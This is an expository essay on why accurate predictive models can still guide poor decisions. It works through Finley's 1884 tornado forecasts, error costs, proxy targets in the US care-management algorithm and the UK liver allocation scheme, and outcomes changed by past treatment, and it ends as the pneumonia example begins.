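# From Predictive Accuracy to a Decision: Error Costs, Constraints and Objectives in High-Stakes Modelling

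## What a prediction reports and what a decision needs

A predictive model uses the known facts of a case to estimate an unknown one. Doctors use such models to estimate the chance that a tumour is malignant, lenders the chance that a borrower will default, and courts the chance that a defendant will offend again. They then use the estimate to decide whether to operate, refuse a loan or order detention. Developers usually test a model by comparing its estimates with what happened in cases they did not use to build it. A close match is good evidence that the estimates are accurate, but it does not show that the resulting decisions are sensible. That also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and whether the model predicts the outcome that matters for the decision.

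Meteorologists were arguing about the difference between an accurate prediction and a good decision as early as 1884. Their argument concerned a set of forecasts small enough to check by hand.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

From March to May 1884 John P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States were favourable for tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results into four counts:

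| | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after these results appeared, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. A letter to *Science* signed "G" had already complained that an "ignoramus in tornado studies" could match such percentages. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that G was Gilbert, though nobody has confirmed it.

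Gilbert traced the fallacy to treating forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult. Tornadoes are rare, so almost any forecast of "no tornado" comes true, and these easy successes far outnumber all other results in the table. Gilbert left them out and deducted the hits expected by chance. Over 2,803 occasions, 51 of them with tornadoes, 100 random tornado forecasts would produce about 1.8 hits on average. On the resulting scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, Finley scored 0.216.

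### When the less accurate forecasts are the better ones

Gilbert had shown that the percentage correct was a poor measure of forecasts. Finley's forecasts were not necessarily worse than none, even though they had more errors. A forecaster who never warned would have made 51 errors, all of them missed tornadoes. Finley made 95, of which 72 were false alarms and 23 were missed tornadoes. We can choose between these records only if we know how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed tornado.

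Suppose that people take shelter whenever a tornado is forecast. Let *P* be the benefit of a warning when a tornado comes, compared with no warning of the same tornado, and let *L* be the loss from a warning when none comes. Compared with never warning, Finley's forecasts gain 28*P* and lose 72*L*, so they are better if *P* is more than 72/28, or about 2.6, times *L*. Warning in every district every time would catch the 23 tornadoes that Finley missed but add 2,680 false alarms, so Finley's forecasts are better than that policy if *P* is less than 2,680/23, or about 116.5, times *L*. Between those limits, they are the best of the three policies. The totals below are in units of *L*.

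| Worth of one correct warning, in false alarms | Never warn | Follow Finley | Always warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −44 | −2,701 |
| 10 | 0 | 208 | −2,242 |
| 60 | 0 | 1,608 | 308 |
| 200 | 0 | 5,528 | 7,448 |

In the top row, Finley's forecasts score 44 below never issuing a warning, which is exactly the difference between his 95 errors and the 51 made by never warning. Ranking forecasts by the percentage correct is therefore equivalent to setting *P* and *L* equal. Few people would agree that a needless hour in a cellar is as bad as meeting a tornado in the open, and once a correct warning is worth three needless hours, Finley's forecasts rank above never warning.

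The philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce published a calculation of this kind late in 1884, in a two-page article, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. Peirce's average profit per prediction is

(*P* × hits − *L* × false alarms) / number of forecasts.

When *P* is ten times *L*, Finley's forecasts yield an average profit per forecast of 208/2,803, or 0.074, of the loss from one false alarm. Murphy thinks Peirce's calculation may be the first mathematical treatment of the value of weather forecasts. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) explains that dividing Peirce's profit by *P* gives net benefit, a measure that medical researchers now use widely.

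Peirce offered a second index in the same article, for the "science of the method" as distinct from its profit. It is the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast minus the share of tornado-free occasions on which he gave a false alarm, or 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523. Never warning and always warning both score zero, so Gilbert's objection does not apply to it. However, one extra hit raises the index by 1/51 and one extra false alarm lowers it by 1/2,752, so a hit counts for as much as about 54 false alarms. That ratio comes from the rarity of tornadoes in the spring of 1884, not from anyone's judgement of what a warning is worth.

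The break-even figure of 2.6 is an average over the season, and the monthly figures vary considerably. In March Finley had 6 hits and 37 false alarms, so a correct warning had to be worth more than 6.2 false alarms to justify following his forecasts. In April he had 11 hits and 14 false alarms, which lowered the threshold to 1.3. Someone who valued a correct warning at four false alarms would have done better to ignore the March forecasts but follow the April ones. In the eight-hour forecasts for May, with 8 hits, 2 false alarms and 6 misses, Finley even beat "never" on plain accuracy, by 98.6% to 97.5%. The counts are small, so luck may account for part of the variation.

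Wolff, Goodnight and colleagues (2025) report in *Reflecting on a Decade of Formalized Tornado Emergencies* that 69% of US tornado warnings prove false, compared with Finley's 72%. The two figures are a poor comparison of skill, because a modern warning covers a much smaller area for a much shorter time. A 69% rate means 2.2 false alarms for every correct warning, which is reasonable only if one correct warning does more good than 2.2 false alarms do harm. The US National Weather Service also issues a rarer alert, the "tornado emergency", for confirmed tornadoes that threaten catastrophic damage. Only 3 of the 89 emergencies in the study were false alarms, but emergencies covered just 18% of the tornadoes that killed someone. A service that issued only emergencies in order to minimise false alarms would therefore leave most deadly tornadoes without a warning.

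### The basic measures of predictive performance

Finley's table also helps define some terms. The *target* is the quantity a model is trained to predict, here whether a tornado occurs in a given district and period. The *label* is the recorded value of the target. Finley's labels came from more than 800 reporting stations, which he thought too few for the territory, and some reports had not arrived when the article went to press. If a tornado was predicted but nobody reported it, the table would count a hit as a false alarm. Errors in the labels therefore affect every measure computed from them.

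The *test set* is the collection of labelled cases, held out from training, on which developers measure performance. Finley made his forecasts before the weather arrived, so the whole spring can serve as a test set. A *false positive* is a case in which the decision-maker acts and the event would not have occurred; a *false negative* is a case in which the event occurs and the decision-maker has not acted. If each tornado forecast leads to a warning, Finley's table holds 72 false positives and 23 false negatives. *Accuracy* is the share of cases that the model classifies correctly, and the *base rate* is the share in which the event occurs, here 51/2,803 or 1.8%. Gilbert's point holds for any rare event. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make the same point about medicine, where the rarer the disease,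 the easier it is to beat a model's accuracy by calling every patient low-risk.

Most modern models give each case a *score*, a number that rises with the estimated likelihood of the event and is often a probability. Two properties of scores matter most. The first, *discrimination*, is how well they rank cases. It is usually measured by the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. Finley's yes-or-no forecasts are scores with only two values. If we pair each of the 51 tornado occasions with each of the 2,752 others, the forecasts rank 53.5% of the pairs correctly and 1.2% the wrong way round, and tie on the rest. Counting a tie as half gives an AUC of 0.76. A forecaster who never warns ties on every pair and gets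 0.5, so AUC reflects information in Finley's forecasts that accuracy does not.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts and 0.9% of his other forecasts, so a well-calibrated forecaster with the same information would have announced "28%" and "0.9%". Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Someone who announced the base rate of 1.8% every time would have been right on average over the season without telling people anything about where to expect danger.

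A model can also rank patients well but give useless probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues discuss ADNEX, which estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women its AUC was 0.91, but 23% more tumours were malignant than its probabilities implied. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but even women at very high risk would then appear to need no advanced surgery. Measures of discrimination and calibration also leave out the consequences of an error. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUC value makes a model useful, and that good discrimination and calibration together still do not justify using it.

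### What a decision adds

A decision is a choice among actions whose results depend on an uncertain outcome. In Finley's case, two actions (warning or staying silent) and two outcomes (a tornado or none) give four possible results. The forecast is evidence only about which outcome to expect. The decision-maker has to supply the list of actions and the value of each result, or at least the two differences *P* and *L*. The limits of 2.6 and 116.5 are the odds against a tornado after each kind of forecast, 72 to 28 when a tornado was forecast and 2,680 to 23 when none was. Warning is the better choice when the benefit of having warned of a tornado, measured in false alarms, exceeds those odds. The same comparison yields the general formula for the threshold, the predicted probability at or above which the decision-maker acts.

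Others in the debate saw that the value of a forecast also depends on who uses it. By Murphy's account, Nichols argued in 1890 that a low probability could justify a tornado warning even though it would not justify an ordinary forecast of rain. Nichols wanted to compare what people gained by using the forecasts with what they would have gained from their own knowledge of the weather. The climatologist Wladimir Köppen added in 1893 that two people could value the same forecasts very differently, since one of them might have seen the bad weather coming anyway. Using a single pair of values for *P* and *L* is therefore a simplification, as is assuming that people take shelter when told to and that the seventieth false alarm does no more harm than the first.

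### Two modern accounts of the gap

The same gap came up in machine learning in an argument about *interpretability*, roughly the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its outputs. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the common performance measures need only predictions and labels. Because people ask for interpretations as well, Lipton infers that they have aims these measures don't capture. On this view, the demand arises from a mismatch between performance on a test set and the real consequences of using the model.

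Lipton gives the example of an employer who wants to hire productive staff ethically and legally. Of these aims, only productivity lends itself to a formula that a training procedure can maximise. A mismatch can also arise when the model operates in a different setting from the one that produced its training data. Lipton also considers courts that use predictions of reoffending to decide whom to detain, and notes that accuracy and AUC offer little assurance that the resulting decisions are acceptable. However, people's demand for a model they can understand does not prove that its training objective omits something they need. Lipton concedes that a person may simply feel more at ease with a familiar kind of model, even when understanding it serves no further purpose.

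Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, draw a sharper line, between uncertainty and incompleteness. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can put a number on the uncertainty and reason with it. A problem is incomplete when its formal statement leaves out something that matters, so that no calculation within that statement can reveal the omission. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations where this happens:

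- a scientist wants knowledge, and cannot say in advance what form it will take;
- engineers cannot list every way in which a complex system may fail;
- a notion of fairness is too abstract to encode, or a bias is one that nobody anticipated;
- the system optimises a stand-in for the real goal, such as cholesterol control with no regard to whether patients will keep to the treatment;
- two goals conflict, such as privacy and accuracy, and nobody has settled how to trade one for the other.

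Finley's table has both kinds of gap. The outcome of a tornado forecast is uncertain, since a tornado follows only 28% of them, and another season of records would make that figure more precise. The table is also incomplete because it lacks the ratio of *P* to *L*, which no number of records in the same format would supply.

Both works treat the gap as a reason to want models that people can understand. If a reviewer cannot write down a requirement in full, no score can test for it, but the reviewer may still recognise a violation after seeing what the model relies on. This argument is good where nobody can list the requirements beforehand, but weaker where people could state what is missing if asked. For example, understanding how Finley read his weather maps would not reveal what a warning is worth to the people in the tornado's path, and someone would have to ask them. An explanation can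 also expose a fault without fixing it, and it helps only readers who can follow it. Lipton doubts that any class of model guarantees that they can, since a linear model with very many inputs may be harder to follow than a small neural network.

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe explanation as one of several ways to make such gaps visible. They consider it unnecessary when a bad result would do little harm, or when a system has been studied and used long enough that people trust it despite its imperfections, as with aircraft collision avoidance. They also note that researchers have defined some forms of fairness and privacy precisely enough to work on them without interpretability. Depending on what is missing, it may be better to change the target, quantify an error cost, impose a fixed rule, pass difficult cases to a person or run a trial.

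### Questions for a reviewer

Test results therefore leave several questions open for anyone deciding whether to let an accurate model guide a high-stakes decision. The order of these questions matters. For example, nobody can judge how serious an error is before settling what the model should predict.

1. Is the target the right one, and do the labels record it faithfully? In Finley's table a tornado over empty prairie counts the same as one that goes through a town.
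2. What does each kind of error cost, and who bears the cost?
3. At those costs, do decisions based on the model turn out better than always acting, never acting or carrying on as before?
4. Which variables does the model rely on, and are they acceptable grounds for the decision?
5. Which requirements must hold in every single case, whatever accuracy they cost?
6. Does the new case resemble the training conditions, meaning the population, measurements, practices and period behind the data? Three spring months east of the Rocky Mountains are poor evidence about tornadoes in autumn.
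7. Does using the model improve what happens to people? Finley's table records forecasts and tornadoes, and has no column for whether anyone took shelter.

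## Choosing what the model should predict

Before developers can train a model, they have to choose its target. Decision-makers often care about something nobody has recorded, such as which patients most need help, so developers train the model to predict a *proxy*, a recorded quantity such as medical bills that stands in for the goal. A model can predict a proxy almost perfectly and still direct help to the wrong people, and the usual performance tests will not reveal this problem.

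### Why test scores cannot expose a wrong target

Suppose a hospital wants to find the patients with the greatest need for care. Call a patient's need *G*, for goal, and the recorded facts about the patient *X*. Nobody has measured *G*, so the developers use a label *Y*, the patient's medical spending over the following year.

1. Training searches for the model *f* whose predictions *f*(*X*) have the smallest average error against *Y*. If the error is the squared difference, the best possible model predicts the average spending of patients with the same recorded facts, written E[*Y* | *X*].
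2. Testing compares *f*(*X*) with *Y* in the test set.
3. *G* appears in neither calculation. Two hospitals with identical records of *X* and *Y* would get identical test scores, even if spending followed need closely in one hospital and badly in the other.
4. No score computed from *f*(*X*) and *Y* can therefore tell the two hospitals apart. This applies to accuracy, AUC and calibration alike.

If need and spending are on the same scale, the gap between the prediction and what the hospital wants to know has two parts:

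*f*(*X*) − E[*G* | *X*] = (*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*]) + (E[*Y* | *X*] − E[*G* | *X*]).

More data and better training shrink the first bracket. The second depends on the choice of label, and it stays the same size even when the model predicts that label perfectly.

Some mismatches between label and goal are harmless. If spending equals need plus random noise, and the noise averages zero among patients with the same recorded facts, the second bracket is zero. If every unit of need cost exactly $1,000, spending would be in the wrong units but would still rank patients correctly. A mismatch does damage when the relation between label and goal differs across kinds of patients, because an accurate model reproduces that difference in its rankings.

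### A worked example

Let spending equal need multiplied by access, where access is 1.0 in group A and 0.7 in group B. People in group B might live further from a clinic or find it harder to take time off work, so the same illness leads to fewer appointments and smaller bills. A care programme admits everyone whose predicted spending is at least 7, and the model predicts spending without error.

| Need | Spending, group A | Admitted | Spending, group B | Admitted |
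|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.0 | no | 4.2 | no |
| 7 | 7.0 | yes | 4.9 | no |
| 8 | 8.0 | yes | 5.6 | no |
| 9 | 9.0 | yes | 6.3 | no |
| 10 | 10.0 | yes | 7.0 | yes |

Patients in group A are admitted if their need is at least 7, but patients in group B must have a need of at least 7/0.7 = 10. If each group has ten patients, one at each level of need from 1 to 10, the programme admits four from group A and one from group B. It turns away a patient in group B with a need of 9 while admitting a patient in group A with a need of 7.

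The model passes every conventional test. Its error is zero, its AUC for identifying patients who will spend at least 7 is 1, and its predictions match actual spending in both groups. Even a check against true need could miss the problem if it produced only one overall figure. If high need means a need of 7 or more, predicted spending correctly ranks 93 of the 96 possible pairs of a high-need and a lower-need patient, for an AUC of 0.97. Yet the programme reaches all four high-need patients in group A and only one of the four in group B. To detect this disparity, a reviewer has to compare the groups at the same score or count who gets in from each group at the threshold.

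Moving the threshold does not solve the problem. A cut-off of 4.9 admits group B patients with a need of 7 or more, but it also admits group A patients with a need of 4.9 or more. Dividing each patient's spending by access would recover need exactly, but the hospital would have to know how access differs between the groups, which means measuring need directly in at least some patients.

Psychologists who design tests call an unmeasured quantity of this kind a *construct*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct its users have in mind. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, call a failure of construct validity a target-construct mismatch. In their experience, developers can almost never measure the true construct accurately. A reviewer should therefore expect a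 mismatch and try to find out how large it is and whom it affects.

### Medical spending as a proxy for illness

An algorithm widely used in American health care had almost the same structure as the example. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Health systems use it to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools like it score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

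The study covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict their total medical spending in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

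Obermeyer and colleagues used medical records to compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their glycated haemoglobin, which reflects blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers estimate that differences of this size imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

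At the same score, however, Black and White patients had nearly the same costs, which were what the algorithm was trained to predict. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A reviewer who checked calibration by race would have passed the algorithm. Both findings can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

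Raw averages do not show this difference either. Black patients in the sample cost more than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker, with an average of 1.90 active conditions against 1.20. Dividing cost by conditions gives about $4,440 for Black patients and $6,280 for White patients, a ratio of 0.71. This calculation is crude, since people without chronic illness also have medical bills, but the result happens to be close to the access figure in the worked example.

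Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the gap in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that it may come from transport problems, the demands of jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to White doctors. Compared with White patients, Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

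To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated a selection without the health gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation sorts patients by the illnesses they turned out to have, which a model would have to predict, so this increase doesn't show how much a better algorithm would achieve.

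For a more realistic estimate, the researchers ran a second experiment. They trained three models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest. "Avoidable" costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
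|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models is the best at finding what its own label records, so the model that scores highest on accuracy will be the one trained on the label used to measure it. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Replacing cost with chronic conditions as the label nearly doubles the Black share of the top group. However, the new top group accounts for about a quarter less cost than the cost model's top group, which is a real loss to anyone trying to control spending.

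The manufacturer had a reasonable case for predicting cost, since one purpose of these programmes is to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues report that costs do not fall overall. The programmes mainly prevent the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. Illness is also an imperfect target. A health system wants to enrol the patients who will benefit most and assumes that these are the sickest, but an extra nurse may not be able to help some very sick patients.

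The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those they enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if the doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the data, inputs and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some improvement on a count of illnesses was likely because the new label included health, so blood pressure or blood sugar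 would have been a more independent check. They later collaborated, without payment, on a broader measure of health for a future version of the product.

### Five-year survival as a proxy for years of life

Differences in access distorted the spending label. A label can also fail to reflect the goal because it covers too short a period, as happened when the UK changed how it allocates livers for transplant.

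Until 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its patients by estimated need. Since March 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme has instead matched most livers from donors after brain death to named patients across the country. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the scheme's expected results as more life-years from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

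The scheme relies on the Transplant Benefit Score. When a liver becomes available, one statistical model predicts how long each patient would survive on the list without a transplant, and another predicts how long they would survive with that liver. The score is the second prediction minus the first. The calculation uses 28 characteristics of the donor and the patient. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and if it is declined, the offer goes to the patient with the next highest score.

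*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes how the designers arrived at this rule. They built both models from national records and then simulated allocation in a separate group of patients. One simulation used only survival on the list, another used only survival after transplant, and another used the difference between the two. They compared the results by deaths on the list and years of life, and chose the rule that used the difference.

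Both models predict survival only up to five years, because longer follow-up data were not readily available. A 30-year-old who would live 3 years without a transplant and 40 years with one would gain 37 years, while a 65-year-old who would live 1 year without and 12 years with one would gain 11. With survival capped at five years, the younger patient's gain counts as 5 − 3 = 2 years and the older patient's as 5 − 1 = 4, so the older patient gets the liver. Testing the models against five-year survival would give the same result however long the patients lived afterwards.

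In 2024 researchers examined how age affects the score, using synthetic data and the records of 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit. The table gives the median results. UKELD, the UK End-stage Liver Disease score, uses blood tests to estimate the severity of illness.

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant, in days | 861 | 263 |
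| Predicted survival with a transplant, in days | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by UKELD, and by two scores used abroad, but the older group's benefit score was nearly twice as high. Almost all of the difference comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which differs by 598 days. Predicted survival with a transplant differs by only 26 days, because both groups are close to the five-year ceiling (1,826 days). The ceiling adds nothing to an older patient's score, but it excludes the later years of life that would have counted in a younger patient's favour, so the older patient's shorter expected survival on the list determines the ranking. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the scheme mostly measures urgency, although it was designed to measure benefit.

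The effect was considerable at scores likely to bring an offer. An older patient could reach such a score with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates highly urgent disease. The study was limited to patients from one unit, and according to its discussion of waiting-list data, biases in the data may make the score's survival predictions inaccurate. Past transplant decisions can also affect such data.

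In 2015, before the scheme began, a patient group objected that capping the horizon at five years would understate the benefit to younger people, according to Narayanan and colleagues. Public descriptions of the scheme still emphasised the list of inputs. Checking those inputs for unfair variables would not have revealed the cap, because the cap is part of the target.

Some critics overstated the effect. A liver specialist told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three financial years, and another 285 through other routes. Younger patients were therefore not completely excluded, but these numbers don't show whether they were at a disadvantage, which depends on how many were waiting and how ill they were.

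### The case for the scheme

There is a good case for the scheme. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in its first two years and that survival after transplant did not get worse. Giving more livers to older patients also evened out death rates across the age range. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) follows adult patients by the year they joined the non-emergency transplant list. "Lost" here means they died waiting or left the list because their condition had worsened.

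| Joined the list | Lost within one year | Lost within two years | Transplanted within one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 11% | 14% | 65% |
| 2015/16 | 10% | 12% | 67% |
| 2016/17 | 11% | – | 71% |
| *Scheme begins* | | | |
| 2018/19 | 6% | 9% | 74% |
| 2019/20 | 8% | 9% | 70% |
| 2020/21 | 12% | 14% | 61% |
| 2021/22 | 9% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022/23 | 9% | 12% | 60% |
| 2023/24 | 8% | 13% (first six months) | 61% |

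The one-year losses have mostly stayed below their old level, except in the first year of the pandemic. The two-year losses fell at first but have since returned to roughly their old level. A smaller share of patients now gets a transplant within a year, so the scheme may be doing well in harder conditions. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the score from that of the move to national allocation, which happened at the same time and which Narayanan and colleagues think may account for part of the gain. A score that mostly measures urgency should do best on deaths on the list, but those deaths don't measure years of life beyond the horizon.

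Donor livers are scarce, so some rule is needed to choose quickly between patients who may each have a strong claim to the same one. The older alternatives are also statistical scores. UKELD predicts the severity of disease from a few blood tests and doesn't account for how long a patient will live with the new organ, so going back to it would replace one imperfect target with another.

The score compares having a transplant with never having one, but a patient who can survive three years on the list, like the 30-year-old in the example, may be offered another liver next year. If that offer comes, passing over the younger patient now loses much less than 37 years of life. The wait can be long, however. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, includes the account of someone who waited more than three years and became too ill to work.

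Extending the horizon would require a judgement about fairness as well as better data. A score that counted every remaining year of life would heavily favour the young, and older patients could fairly object. The joint response accepts that fewer people now die waiting, but it asks the scheme's managers to give more weight to life beyond five years and to include quality of life. Poor health while waiting would raise a patient's priority if the score counted it as need, but a disability that a transplant cannot cure would lower that priority if the score adjusted future years for their expected quality.

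An official review has now considered these questions. PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025), a response to the review's September 2025 draft, reports that the draft recommended against using age as an unadjusted variable in a revised scheme. The draft proposed a score based on need that would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD, but acknowledged a shortage of validated tools for measuring quality of life in these patients. It also recommended an appeal process for patients, standard extra points for certain diagnoses, and a tool that would let people calculate their own scores. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had completed its review and that implementation would follow.

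### A procedure for choosing the target

The first step is to write down the goal in a sentence that mentions no database field. For the care programme it might be "find the patients whose health will improve most with extra nursing and appointments", which is clearly different from "find the patients who will cost the most". If there are two goals, as with life-years and deaths on the waiting list, the people responsible should decide which takes priority when they conflict. They should also say how far into the future the goal extends, because otherwise the model will default to whatever period the available records cover.

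The next step is to list the candidate labels, including some that would require new data, and to ask what could change each one while the goal stayed the same. For example, medical spending falls when people cannot get to a clinic. Obermeyer and colleagues also note that recorded crime rises where the police look harder, and that a supervisor's rating of an employee may reflect prejudice. It is equally useful to ask what could change the goal without changing the label. For example, a patient's survival from the sixth year onwards can change greatly without affecting a five-year label.

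The candidate labels then need to be compared on measures of the goal that were not used as labels. The simplest way is to train one model per label on the same data, as in the experiment on spending and illness, and use these measures to compare the patients each model ranks highest. The measures should not share the label's distortion. A count of diagnoses is better than spending, but people who seldom see a doctor also have fewer diagnoses, so the count may still understate their illness. Blood tests are less prone to this problem, but only if patients come in for them. Examining a random sample of patients would be better still, and the sample need not be large to reveal a gap as wide as the one in the worked example.

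This comparison may not produce a clear winner. For preventing hospital emergencies, predicting avoidable costs captures 21.5% of the relevant spending, compared with 18.2% for predicting chronic conditions. But predicting chronic conditions is better for reaching the sickest people. Someone still has to choose the goal, though the data can show how much each choice gives up.

Someone should also work out who gains and who loses under each label, using the threshold or number of places that will apply in practice. In a care programme with 1,000 places, changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions would raise the number of Black patients from 141 to 267. The 126 extra places would come from patients who are expensive but have fewer chronic conditions, and a reviewer should find out who they are before approving the change. Groupings other than race are also worth checking. In the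 liver scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received offers through the score, because the scheme used a separate model for them that predicted they would live longer than otherwise identical patients without cancer. Narayanan and colleagues note that the fault was not obvious from either model's coefficients and that researchers found it only when they simulated a population of patients. The scheme's managers revised the models in 2022.

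Modellers should also record the chosen label, the reasons for it, its known gaps and what would justify reconsidering it. The designers of the liver score used five years because longer records were not readily available. The patient organisations pointed out that more data existed by 2025. Had the designers written "extend the horizon when ten-year data become available" and named a person with the authority and budget to do so, that person would have had a reason to act. PSC Support complains that some agreed changes to the scheme had waited more than five years for implementation. If no available label is close enough to the goal, the options are to collect better data or make the decision without a model.

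## Correcting for outcomes that past decisions changed

A label can record the right event and still mislead, because past decisions may have changed how often the event happened. Suppose a hospital predicts death itself instead of a proxy, and records every death correctly. Some patients survived only because doctors treated them. The records show how patients fared with the care they received, but a doctor deciding whether to treat a new patient needs to know what would happen without treatment.

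*Decision dependence* is the effect of past decisions on the outcomes recorded in the data. Because of it, if doctors treated only some of a group of similar patients, the group's average recorded outcome can differ widely from the average if nobody had treated any of them.

Let *X* be the facts known before the decision and *Y* the recorded outcome. Let *T* be 1 if doctors treated the patient and 0 if they did not, and let *Y*(0) be the outcome the patient would have without treatment. The average outcome under past practice is E[*Y* | *X*], and the average without treatment is E[*Y*(0) | *X*]. For a treated patient, *Y*(0) is *counterfactual*, meaning that it is the outcome of a decision doctors did not make, so nobody can observe it.

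Ordinary training estimates E[*Y* | *X*], which is the right quantity for forecasting, for example, a hospital's deaths next winter if its doctors keep working as they do now. Someone deciding whether to treat a patient needs the expected outcome without treatment, E[*Y*(0) | *X*], and preferably the expected outcome with treatment as well, since the benefit of treatment is the difference between the two.

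### A worked example

Suppose a disease affects two groups of 1,000 patients each. In group A, 30% die without treatment and 10% die with it. Doctors know these patients are vulnerable and treat 90% of them, so the recorded death rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%. In group B, 15% die without treatment, and doctors have never treated anyone.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated | Recorded death rate | Death rate without treatment |
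|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 90 | 100 | 30 | 12% | 30% |
| Group B | 0 | – | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 15% |

A model that reproduces the records perfectly ranks group B as riskier, although patients in group A are twice as likely to die if left untreated. If the hospital can treat only 1,000 patients and follows this ranking, it treats all of group B and none of group A, and 300 people in group A die. Treating all of group A instead would lead to 100 deaths in group A and 150 in group B, or 250 in total. Following the model leads to at least 50 more deaths, even if the treatment saves everyone in group B.

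The ranking also depends on what share of group A doctors treated in the past, because treatment lowers the group's recorded death rate. If they had treated only half of it, the recorded rate would have been 20% and the model would have ranked the groups correctly. The model ranks them in the wrong order once doctors treat more than 75% of group A.

On the recorded deaths, a model that ranks group B above group A has an AUC of 0.53, while a model with the correct ranking has an AUC of 0.47, which is worse than chance. A developer who chose between them by this conventional measure would reject the correct model, even though using it could save lives.

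### Asthma and pneumonia

Researchers came close to this mistake in the mid-1990s, when they compared machine learning methods for predicting deaths from pneumonia. About 10% of pneumonia patients died, and the predictions would help decide whom to admit (Caruana, 2017, *Transparent ML*). Low-risk patients would go home with antibiotics and instructions to call if they felt no better. The most accurate method was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86.

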